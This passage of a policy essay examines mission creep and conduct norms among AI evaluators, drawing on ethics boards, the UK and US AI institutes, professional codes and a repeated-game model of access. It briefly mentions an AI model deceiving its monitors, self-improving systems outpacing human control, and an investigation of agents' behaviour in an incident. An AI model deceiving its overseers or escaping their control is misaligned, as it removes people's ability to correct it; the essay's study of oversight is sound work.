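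None of this measures mission creep, because the ratings covered programmes that the government had recognised and funded, and so could not show whether an agency had exceeded its mandate. Carrigan compared agencies with different sets of tasks, which is weaker evidence than following one agency before and after it took on a new task. Legislators may also give more programmes to agencies that work on hard problems, and those agencies might have scored badly even without the extra programmes. For the fourth step of the test, his work suggests that an evaluator adding a second kind of dangerous capability to its tests is less of a concern than one that starts promoting the companies it examines.

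### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards review studies on people before researchers may begin them. The press revealed in 1972 that US government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. Two years later, Congress required such boards at institutions seeking federal money for biomedical or behavioural research.

The Canadian sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who had sat on his university's research ethics board, argued in *Ethics Creep* (2004) that such boards were extending review to new groups and activities and regulating more closely the research they already covered. He thought that members tended to imagine what might go wrong in a study without estimating how likely it was. Haggerty drew on his own experience, which is good evidence of how a rule can grow in use but poor evidence of how often this happens.

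A group at the University of Illinois, led by C. K. Gunsalus, made a similar charge against American boards in *Mission Creep in the IRB World* (2006), a short article in *Science*, and in a white paper published in a journal the next year. They argued that the workload had grown beyond what boards could handle well. They blamed unclear definitions, fear of lawsuits and government sanctions, and a system that rewarded paperwork over attention to difficult ethical questions. They wanted boards to stop reviewing journalism and oral history and to concentrate on the riskiest research.

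Defenders of ethics review disputed the critics on both facts and principle. Adam Hedgecoe, a sociologist who had observed ethics committees in Britain's health service, argued in 2008 that they were less hostile to social research than critics claimed. Sean Jennings (2012), replying to the historian Zachary Schrag, argued that independent review rests on general moral obligations and does not need a record of scandals in each discipline. That argument could justify giving boards a wide mandate now, but it can't show that they already had one.

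The four questions have different answers for different parts of the growth in the United States. Congress included behavioural research in its 1974 law, so reviewing it was not creep, even though a medical scandal had prompted the law. Boards came to review studies without federal money largely because universities had promised to apply the federal rules to all their research, a choice the universities were entitled to make for their own staff. Oral history is less clear, because regulations of 1981 defined research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and people disagreed about whether an interview about one person's life qualified. Under the same regulations, boards were not to count a study's possible long-range effects on public policy as a risk, so a board that rejected a study on that ground would have exceeded its mandate on any reading.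 The harm remains uncertain, because neither Haggerty nor the Illinois group measured whether dangerous medical studies received worse review as a result of the growth.

The US government revised these regulations, known as the Common Rule because many federal agencies share them, in January 2017. Most of the changes took effect two years later. The revised rule no longer covers journalism, biography and oral history that focus on particular individuals, and it ended routine yearly review for most low-risk studies. The government dropped an earlier proposal to let researchers use an online tool to determine whether their own studies were exempt. Critics therefore got the change they wanted on oral history, but the boards kept their authority over behavioural research and much of their control over which studies needed review.

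### The Audit Commission

Parliament created the Audit Commission in 1982 to appoint auditors for local councils in England and Wales and to study whether councils gave value for money. From 2002, the Commission graded whole councils on a scale from excellent to poor. By 2009, it also oversaw the audit of health bodies, published performance indicators, inspected council services and led joint assessments of public services in each area of England.

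Most of this growth came from Parliament and ministers. Acts of 1990 and 1992 added health bodies and performance indicators, an Act of 1999 added inspections, and ministers announced the grading of councils in a 2001 white paper. The Commission's leaders may have suggested some of these ideas, though the statutes would not show this. These additions were still not mission creep in the strict sense, because the people who made them were entitled to widen the mandate.

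Eric Pickles, the communities secretary, announced in August 2010 that he would abolish the Audit Commission, and expected to save £50 million a year. He complained that it had stopped championing taxpayers and become an arm of central government. He was objecting to how added tasks had changed the Commission. Ministers wanted it to audit councils, help them improve and grade them on the government's behalf, a conflict similar to the one Carrigan studied.

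The Commission closed in March 2015. Private firms took over the audits that its own staff had done, and a new company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chose auditors for most councils. Sir Tony Redmond's review for the government (2020) found that about 40% of audits for 2018–19 had missed their deadline and that no single body was responsible for the whole system. For 2022–23, auditors finished only five of 467 audits on time. In December 2024, the government proposed a new Local Audit Office to bring the system's functions back together.

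Abolition was only one cause of this collapse. Audit fees had fallen, firms were short of qualified staff, regulators had begun to demand more work on each audit, and the pandemic caused further delays. But Pickles had complained mainly about the tasks that ministers had added, and abolition also broke up the original task. A government that worries about a body's growth can remove the added tasks and leave the rest, as the US government did with oral history.

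### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and those responsible denied that its work was changing. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that it had focused on security from the start.

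The Institute's founding paper is evidence against them. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2023) listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects for evaluation, and ways of finding bias in training data among possible research projects. On the day of his statement, Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that he had "instructed" the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere and had "launched" a team on criminal misuse.

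Hogarth's claim is easier to defend if the baseline is the Institute's past work. In *Our First Year*, the Institute's account of its work to November 2024, Ilott and Leung reported evaluations of 16 models. The tests covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society, but the account did not mention bias. The minister may have removed a subject on which the Institute had done little.

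Later ministers have added more tasks, most recently in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The table compares the main changes with the founding paper.

| Change | Founding paper, 2023 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Bias dropped, February 2025 | Listed for testing and research | Kyle, as technology secretary |
| Criminal misuse team, February 2025 | Cyber-crime listed, but not fraud or child sexual abuse | Kyle |
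| Leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, February 2025 | Open-source systems already in scope | Kyle |
| Ways to contain incidents with AI agents, October 2026 | Not listed | The AI minister, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine |
| Proposals for international standards and help for other countries, November 2026 | Support for standardisation and foreign partnerships listed | The prime minister, according to 10 Downing Street |

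On this record, none of the five changes is mission creep, because a minister made or announced each decision. But the Institute had acted before ministers did on two of these subjects. Its societal impacts team had begun to look at criminal misuse before Kyle created a separate team. Ilott and Leung already described developing global standards as one of the Institute's three lines of work, in place of the information exchange listed in the founding paper. They had also reworded the mission, from minimising surprise to giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The founding paper allowed the Institute to adjust its activities within its mission, which probably covers all of this. Still, even though the official announcement will credit the minister, a body that starts work on a small scale and later wins a minister's approval has helped to write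 its own mandate.

The AI Security Institute also continues to study subjects less closely connected to security. In June 2026, it published a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The better reading of the 2025 announcement is that Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech and left the Institute's other work on society in place. Someone who took the announcement as the whole mandate could call the test mission creep.

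Critics of the 2025 change worried more about what the Institute had lost. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. Kyle was entitled to narrow the remit, so the Institute does not under-reach by leaving bias out. His assurance that the department deals with bias elsewhere is less convincing, because the scheme he named supports the development of solutions to bias rather than testing the most advanced models for it.

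### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

According to a 2024 report summarised in Burges Salmon's *AI safety institutes*, the American and British institutes both began as technical bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The American institute's strategic vision of May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, changed this in a public statement on 3 June 2025. He kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the work on guidelines, and told the renamed center to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The list no longer included individual rights. He also asked the center to assess foreign AI systems and international competition in AI, to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and to represent American interests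 against what he considered burdensome foreign regulation.

Congress had not fixed the institute's remit in a statute, so the secretary who oversaw it could make these changes. The center's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek included a test of how often its models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The president had directed the center in his AI Action Plan that July to examine Chinese models for such narratives, so this test was also authorized, though a technical agency grading political content may look like a clear case of mission creep.

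The new mandate has a different weakness, the one Carrigan found most damaging. The center must look for dangers in American companies' products while also helping those companies against foreign regulators. The British government kept such roles further apart. On the day it renamed its Institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to promote economic growth, but it gave that work to another unit. The American center also has little money for its longer list of tasks. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British Institute's budget. The report calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which suggests its name has changed again.

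### When growth is proper adaptation

An evaluator sometimes has to change its work to stay faithful to its mandate. The British Institute's mission was to minimise surprise, which it could not do with a fixed list of tests. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that in a letter the prime minister cited in November 2026, the Institute warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer. The founding paper had already suggested tracking whether AI could help create more powerful systems, so the Institute was giving more attention to an old subject because the danger had grown.

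Refusing all new work also has risks, as the Forest Service's neglect of the spotted owl illustrates. The need for new work may be obvious to outsiders before the principal acts. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the British Institute was not providing adequate assurance that AI systems were safe. It recommended that the British Institute work with sector regulators to evaluate systems in the settings where people use them, and that it be given statutory powers. Only the government and Parliament could grant this wider mandate.

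Staff who find a new danger can make the same argument to their own principal. Suppose an evaluator hired to test a model's hacking skills notices signs that the model is also deceiving its monitors. She should report what she saw, because the people who commissioned the test would want to know. If she then spends three months building tests for deception without asking them, she has begun to change the mandate herself, even if the tests are valuable.

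## Selection, training and professional codes

An evaluator who finds something outside her task, such as signs of deception during a hacking test, may have to decide alone whether to pursue it if her manager is elsewhere and the scope agreement doesn't cover the case. Her decision will depend largely on habits formed by her temperament, her training, and what her colleagues praise or complain about. A written code can reinforce those habits, but the evidence suggests it does little unless somebody enforces it.

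### Recruits, training and colleagues

The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates compared these influences with supervision in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997). They distinguished working towards an agency's goals from shirking (spending effort on something else) and sabotage (acting against the goals). Their evidence included surveys of US federal employees and social workers, and records from observers who accompanied police officers on patrol. Officials' own preferences best explained how hard they worked, followed by the influence of their colleagues. Supervisors had little effect.

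Brehm and Gates found that supervisors had little influence over their subordinates, partly because each had many of them and little time for any one. In their model, officials who are unsure what to do copy others in the same position. The head of an evaluation team would therefore have most control over its conduct when choosing whom to hire, and a recruit would learn to interpret a vague scope agreement mainly by watching colleagues. But Brehm and Gates studied effort, so their findings bear more directly on evaluators who do less than their mandate requires than on those who exceed it, since an evaluator who loves the work may put a great deal of effort into tasks nobody requested.

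Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) bears more directly on the question of scope. Kaufman studied five districts of the US Forest Service, where rangers worked far from headquarters and local people pressed them for favours. The rangers nevertheless followed the Service's policy most of the time. The Service hired mainly graduates of forestry schools, gave them detailed manuals, promoted from within and moved them often, so that they identified with the Service more than with any one town. Kaufman thought that they came to want what the Service wanted. The Service also inspected the districts and made rangers keep a daily diary, so his study cannot separate the effect of habit from that of inspection. Recruiting from one profession probably also made the Service slower to notice the spotted owl, because its staff had learned to think of forests mainly as timber.

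Medicine offers better evidence that early conduct predicts later conduct. In a 2005 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Maxine Papadakis and colleagues compared 235 doctors whom US medical boards had disciplined with 469 similar graduates of the same three medical schools. They found that 39% of the disciplined doctors had a record of unprofessional behaviour at medical school, compared with 19% of the others. Repeated irresponsibility, such as failing to turn up for duties, was a particularly strong predictor. But boards discipline few doctors, so a school that expelled every student with a record of unprofessional behaviour would mostly expel people who would never have been disciplined. A medical school can also watch its students for years and correct them, while an organisation that hires a researcher from an AI company has only a CV, some references and a few interviews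 to go on.

Colleagues can correct only what they can see. For *Peers at Work* (2009), the economists Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti studied cashiers in a supermarket chain. Cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues could see them, but fast colleagues who could not see them had no effect. Scanning groceries is very different from testing AI systems, but the result suggests that people follow a norm partly because someone who shares it is watching.

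Embedding evaluators in a company changes who can observe their work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that binding agreements separate this team from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with a colleague.

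This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents METR's other staff from noticing if the team drifts from its task. Only the six team members and Anthropic's employees could notice, and the employees would have little reason to point out a missing question. If evaluators copy the people around them when unsure, as Brehm and Gates's model implies, some of the people they copy will now work for the company they are examining.

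### What a written code adds

Newcomers may learn rules from a professional code. A code may also help an evaluator under pressure, because she can refuse a request by pointing to the rule instead of accusing anyone of bad faith. If somebody has the power to hear complaints, they can use the code as a standard for judging them.

In their 2010 meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work to try to separate the effect of having a code from the effect of enforcing one. Enforcement was strongly associated with fewer unethical choices. Having a code had no detectable effect once they took account of other features of the organisation, and they suggested this was because codes had become so common that employees no longer noticed them.

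Much of this research relied on surveys, which makes the second finding less certain than it looks. A company that enforces its code probably also has honest managers and careful hiring, and any of these could explain why its staff behave better. Employees who think well of their employer may also report both more enforcement and less misconduct. The first finding is more reliable, because if a code changed behaviour by itself, some effect should have been visible in so much data.

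In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes the decisions of people much like AI evaluators. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and compared them with a control group. The code made no observable difference to the students' or the professionals' decisions.

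The experiment tested the effect of reading a code once, just before making hypothetical choices. It did not test years of training in which teachers and colleagues apply the code to real cases, and no participant faced a penalty. It is good evidence that an evaluation organisation needs to do more than send recruits a code to sign.

The current version of the ACM's code, adopted in 2018, tells members to access computing resources "only when authorized or when compelled by the public good". Requiring authorization gives evaluators a clear rule for staying within scope, but the public-good exception lets an evaluator break it whenever she is sure enough that the public needs her to. That exception is a problem because the evaluators most likely to exceed their mandate out of conviction are the ones who will feel sure.

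Accountancy has long had professional codes, ethics examinations and penalties, but some accountants still treat ethics as a formality. In 2022 the SEC fined the accounting firm EY $100 million because many of its auditors had cheated in examinations. Dozens had shared answers to the ethics test that candidates take to qualify as accountants.

### Professional identity and honesty

Training also gives people an idea of what someone in their job does, and this may influence them more than any rule. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. The employees knew in advance which result would win each toss, and each win could earn them $20.

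Before the tosses, some of the bankers answered questions about their work and others about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. The second group reported winning 51.6% of tosses, which is close to chance, while the group asked about work reported winning 58.2%. Honest tosses win about half the time, so the extra 8.2 percentage points mean that this group reported about 16% of its losing tosses as wins. Similar questions about work had no such effect on people from other industries. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal concluded that the bank's culture encouraged dishonesty in people who were otherwise honest.

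Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment in 2019 with more than 700 bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their profession did not make them significantly less honest. Cohn and his colleagues replied that selective participation might explain the difference, because a bank that doubts its employees' honesty can decline to take part. Practices may also vary between countries and kinds of bank. Together, the two studies support the idea that professional identity can affect honesty in some workplaces, but not that it has the same effect across a whole profession.

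None of these experiments tested whether people stay within a mandate. The bankers who misreported coin tosses knew that they were lying, but an evaluator who goes beyond her task may honestly believe that the mandate covers the extra work, tell the developer what she is doing and describe it in her report. The experiments are more relevant to an evaluator who sells a confidential finding or softens a conclusion because she hopes for a job. A more useful experiment would give evaluators a vague scope agreement and an interesting lead just outside it, and count how many ask for permission before following the lead.

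### Codes for AI auditors

Auditors of algorithms have been trying to form a profession since at least December 2023, when a group of researchers and executives launched the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. They planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification programme, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). Shea Brown, one of the association's founders, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, thought other groups had written plenty of standards for testing systems but had overlooked the people who would apply them, whose backgrounds varied widely.

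One of the founders' main principles was that auditors should be accountable only to the public or a regulator, never to the company whose product they examine. Auditors therefore could not have financial ties to those companies, even though, as Semafor pointed out, the companies may be their clients. The principle is meant to prevent capture. It does less to prevent overreach and could even encourage it, since auditors who believe they work for the public may feel free to ignore limits they agreed with a client.

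If the association issued certificates, it could withdraw one from a member who broke the code. But no law requires AI auditors to belong to the association, so that member could go on working. ForHumanity, a charity that certifies auditors of AI systems, is in a similar position. Its *Code of Ethics* refers the auditors it certifies to laws on confidentiality, intellectual property and bribery, some of which a court could enforce whether or not ForHumanity acted.

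Older professions prohibit misuse of access more explicitly. Under the 2017 rules of Britain's Chartered IIA, the professional body for auditors who work inside organisations, internal auditors may not use information for personal gain or against the organisation's legitimate and ethical objectives. They may take on only work they have the knowledge and skill to do. Members must commit to the body's code when they join, and its complaints procedure is public, according to the Chartered IIA's *Code of Professional Conduct*. The international Institute of Internal Auditors handles breaches by its members, and by those who hold or seek its certificates, under its own bylaws.

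### AEF-1 and the September letter

The organisations that test the most advanced models have a separate group, the AI Evaluator Forum. It has twelve members, and its chair, according to NPR, is Transluce's head of governance. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and SecureBio helped develop it and has adopted it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei and Altman promised to embed evaluators, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people have signed.

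The signatories set five conditions. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent, with no company controlling what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and should be able to speak directly to a company's board. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees.

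SecureBio groups AEF-1's requirements under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and sensitive information. The table combines these requirements with the letter's conditions and separates limits on evaluators from protections for them.

| Subject | Limits on the evaluator | Protections against the developer |
|---|---|---|
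| Access | State publicly when access was too limited for an adequate assessment | The same access as senior staff who assess risk |
| Money and control | Disclose conflicts of interest and refuse payment that depends on the findings | The developer may not own or govern the evaluator |
| Methods and results | Describe them fully enough for readers to interpret | The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the write-up |
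| Sensitive information | Withhold dangerous or proprietary details | The developer may not redact results to hide poor performance |
| Retaliation | Only reasonable methods qualify for protection | No retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives unwelcome findings |

Most of the limits require evaluators to tell readers what they did, which guards against bias and against doing too little. Very little in either document would stop an evaluator from doing too much. The closest thing to a rule about scope is a phrase in the letter's last condition, which gives evaluators privileged access "for the purposes of their evaluations". Neither the letter nor SecureBio's account of AEF-1 contains anything like the internal auditors' rule against using information for personal gain, so an evaluator could obey every condition in the table and still misuse her access.

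This imbalance is understandable, since the Forum's members have so far had more trouble getting enough access than avoiding its misuse. The letter listed demands to companies and was not presented as a full code of conduct. But that means the limits on what an evaluator may do with her access depend on individual contracts, which the developer helps to write.

### Whether anyone can discipline an evaluator

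The Forum's letter includes no process for complaints against evaluators and no penalties. The signatories wrote that conditions like theirs should increasingly be "standardized, codified, and enforced", which suggests that they know enforcement is lacking. AEF-1 relies on a checklist that evaluators complete themselves. The Forum could presumably expel a member that gave false answers, but that would not stop the member from working for any developer willing to accept it.

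In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the Forum, examined the checklist. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The answer can truthfully be no even if a staff member left the provider last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors to declare relevant interests from the previous 48 months.

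Bak-Coleman found examples of each gap. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one of its evaluators was discussing a job with the company, and METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later helped write a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Another researcher joined METR shortly after leaving OpenAI and was credited on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his previous job.

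These cases show that the checklist can miss ties that readers would want to know about, though not that any of the three people changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks was METR's own disclosures section, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) also quotes a stricter internal test at METR, in which staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This is a better question than the one on the checklist, but METR's own staff have to answer it.

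A developer's contract can also override an evaluator's code. SecureBio promises to publish its own report wherever disclosure is appropriate, and says developers have no authority to redact its results to conceal unfavourable findings. But Reuters reported that in October 2026 Anthropic placed SecureBio in the lowest of its three access tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider wider rights once SecureBio had finished its review. Reuters did not report that Anthropic had refused any approval. Still, SecureBio accepted terms that let Anthropic do what the code was meant to prevent, and no professional body was in a position to object on SecureBio's behalf.

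### A field recruited from the companies it examines

Much of the knowledge needed to examine advanced AI systems exists only inside the companies that build them, so evaluators hire from those companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations, and described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees. Bak-Coleman describes people moving repeatedly between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund research on AI risk, and compares them to oil experts who claim to be independent of BP and Shell.

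A former employee of an AI developer may leave out an unwelcome question because they sympathise with old colleagues or hope to return to a well-paid job. Someone who left in protest, as Barnes partly did, may ask too many such questions. An evaluation organisation that hires both kinds of people would do well to find out why each recruit left and assign work accordingly, because their biases may not cancel out if they work on different evaluations.

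Hiring also brings in norms from other fields. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Google DeepMind in 2024, began as a penetration tester, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their own computer systems, usually under a written authorisation that lists the systems the testers may attack, since attacking any other system could be a crime. A recruit with this background will probably be used to checking the scope first. Academic researchers are more likely to have learned to follow an interesting result wherever it leads, which is useful in a university but risky inside somebody else's company.

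New accountants and doctors get this kind of training from their professions. They spend years under supervision, learn methods accepted in their field, and must pass examinations and obtain a licence. AI evaluation has no common route of entry. Rumman Chowdhury, a founder of the auditors' association, told a workshop in October 2024 that the field needed a "robust talent pipeline", according to Freedom to Tinker's summary. The EU's AI Office has since published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on the qualifications and independence to expect of outside evaluators.

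The lack of accepted methods matters even more for keeping to a mandate. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts AI auditing with finance and healthcare, which have established tools, measures and expertise. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. If evaluators agreed on what a proper test for deception required, an outsider could check Apollo's requests to OpenAI against those requirements. An evaluator's colleagues could also cite the requirements, rather than only their own opinion, when telling her that she had gone too far or not far enough.

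Evaluators also lack protection when they follow their own norms. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that at the same workshop the researcher Deb Raji listed barriers that AI auditors face, including a lack of protection against retaliation and little standardisation of audits or certification. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found much the same shortage of shared standards, tools and protections. An evaluator who refuses an improper request may lose the work, whereas a doctor who refuses one can expect other doctors and the profession's regulator to understand why.

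Staff moves between a regulator and the firms it inspects remain a risk even in a mature profession. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of American audit firms. In 2018 the SEC alleged that some of the board's staff had passed confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect to KPMG, at least one of them while seeking a job there. KPMG paid $50 million the next year to settle the SEC's case, which also covered cheating in internal training tests. The people involved had professional training and a clear duty of confidentiality, but the prospect of a job still seems to have mattered more.

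Evaluators could reduce this danger while still hiring people from AI companies. They could bar recruits from assessing their former employer for several years. They could also borrow a rule that Bak-Coleman cites from two American heart associations, which let experts discuss, but not vote on, recommendations that affect companies they have ties to. A former OpenAI engineer could then explain how the company's systems work, and others would decide what to conclude about them.

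*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators between engagements so that they do not become too familiar with one company, much as the Forest Service moved its rangers. Rotation is harder in a small field that works for competing firms. METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so rotating an evaluator could send someone who knows one company's secrets to its rival. According to Clubic, Anthropic already withholds the architecture of its models from METR's team because evaluators may also work for other companies.

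## Reputation and dependence on access

An evaluator who misuses confidential access may not answer to any professional body, but the AI company can refuse her organisation further access. That would be a serious loss for a small organisation whose work consists of examining each new model before release, so such an organisation has a selfish reason to keep to its mandate.

### Restraint as self-interest

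Economists explain this kind of restraint with a model of repeated dealings. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access once per period, such as at each model release, and each period of access is worth v to the evaluator. The evaluator can gain g by breaching the terms of access, perhaps by using a confidential finding to win a contract elsewhere. The developer discovers the breach with probability p and, if it does, never grants the evaluator access again.

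The evaluator also values the future less than the present. Its discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of benefit a period from now. This is lower if the evaluator is impatient or thinks the arrangement may end anyway. Losing all future access costs it:

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

The evaluator suffers this loss only if the developer discovers the breach, so restraint pays when:

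g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

If v is 1 and δ is 0.9, all future access is worth 9. If the developer would discover half of all breaches, the evaluator has reason to resist any gain from a breach up to 4.5. If the developer would discover only one in ten, that limit falls to 0.9, and the evaluator would breach its terms for a gain worth one period of access. The limit is the same for an evaluator that would keep breaching until caught, because it faces the same choice in every period.

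The threat therefore works best against breaches the developer can see. An evaluator who asks the developer for records outside the agreed scope is almost certain to be detected. But if she remembers a trade secret and uses it in other work a year later, the developer may never find out.

The threat of losing access also depends on the evaluator expecting to return. If δ is 0.5, the limit at p = 0.5 is only 0.5. An evaluator on its last engagement has no future access to lose, and neither does an employee who is about to change jobs. She might keep the whole gain from a leak while her former colleagues lose access, so an organisation that depends on access has to police its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it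 by a codename.

### The effect on unwelcome findings

A developer can also end access because it dislikes an honest report. Suppose publishing an unwelcome finding is worth b to the evaluator, because it serves the evaluator's purpose or impresses other people, and that the developer would respond by ending access with probability q. Publishing pays only when:

b ≥ qδv/(1 − δ)

The threat of losing access can suppress honest findings more than it prevents misuse, because the developer always sees a published finding but may never discover a breach. Suppose that v = 1 and δ = 0.9, as before, and that the developer would discover one breach in ten but retaliate against half of all critical reports. The threat would then deter the evaluator from breaches worth up to 0.9 and from publishing honest findings worth up to 4.5.

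Deeper access raises both limits because the evaluator has more to lose. A developer that wants evaluators to stay within their mandates but still report problems has to change p and q separately. It can raise p by logging what evaluators open, and lower q by binding itself not to retaliate or by admitting several evaluators who would all report the same problem, so that excluding one achieves little.

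Retaliation also hurts the developer, since people will ask why a well-known evaluator has disappeared. In May 2026, METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR thought a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. But METR's *Featured Research* lists a partnership on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that September, and METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices the next month, so METR kept its access after at least one severe review. A less prominent evaluator might have lost access, and by September Anthropic had publicly promised to admit outsiders.

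Evaluators may still soften a report because they fear a reaction that never comes. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out.

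This is the clearest documented case in which concern about access influenced a published AI evaluation, and it is documented because the evaluators disclosed it. They appear to have been protecting outside evaluation in general as well as their own chance of being invited back. An evaluator with that motive has even more to lose than v measures, because it also considers the access that other evaluators could lose if it gives offence.

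### Reputation before several audiences

The American political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed a broader account of reputation in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010). He defines an organisation's reputation as the beliefs its audiences hold about its distinctive abilities, role and duties. Some audiences care most about its results, others about its technical skill, moral conduct or compliance with procedure. An organisation can rarely satisfy all of them at once.

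Carpenter's main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of its safety. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The press celebrated Kelsey, and later that year Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

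Carpenter argues that FDA officials had been weighing effectiveness for years before the law required it, so Congress was partly approving what they already did. The agency's reputation gave it more power than its statute alone. Companies designed their research around what they expected its reviewers to want, and were reluctant to challenge the agency.

The FDA also had to protect its reputation. People harmed by a dangerous drug it had approved were easier to identify than patients who suffered while waiting for a good one. This favoured caution until AIDS activists drew attention to the harm caused by delays. They surrounded the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and over the next few years the agency created faster routes to approval.

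In a 2002 study of 450 drugs, Carpenter found that the FDA decided faster on drugs for diseases that had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. This supports his claim that audiences matter, although those diseases may differ in other ways that affect how quickly reviewers can decide.

An organization can improve its reputation with some audiences by exceeding its mandate. The FDA had long said it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes, but in 1996, under commissioner David Kessler, it claimed that authority. This delighted public health groups and improved the agency's reputation with them. The Supreme Court stopped the expansion in 2000, ruling that Congress had never granted the authority. Congress granted it in 2009.

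AI evaluators have a similar mix of audiences. A developer wants an evaluator to answer the agreed question and keep the developer's secrets. Donors who fear a catastrophe may be most impressed by an alarming discovery, even one outside the agreed scope. An evaluator with access to a company's internal messages could win wide press coverage by publishing something unrelated to its test, and that coverage might help the evaluator more than losing the company's trust would hurt it.

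Evaluators' reputation among politicians now matters too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators had been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator facing such attacks has an extra reason not to use inside information in a political campaign, because doing so would prove its critics right. It may also hesitate to publish a sound but alarming result that those critics would dismiss as ideology.

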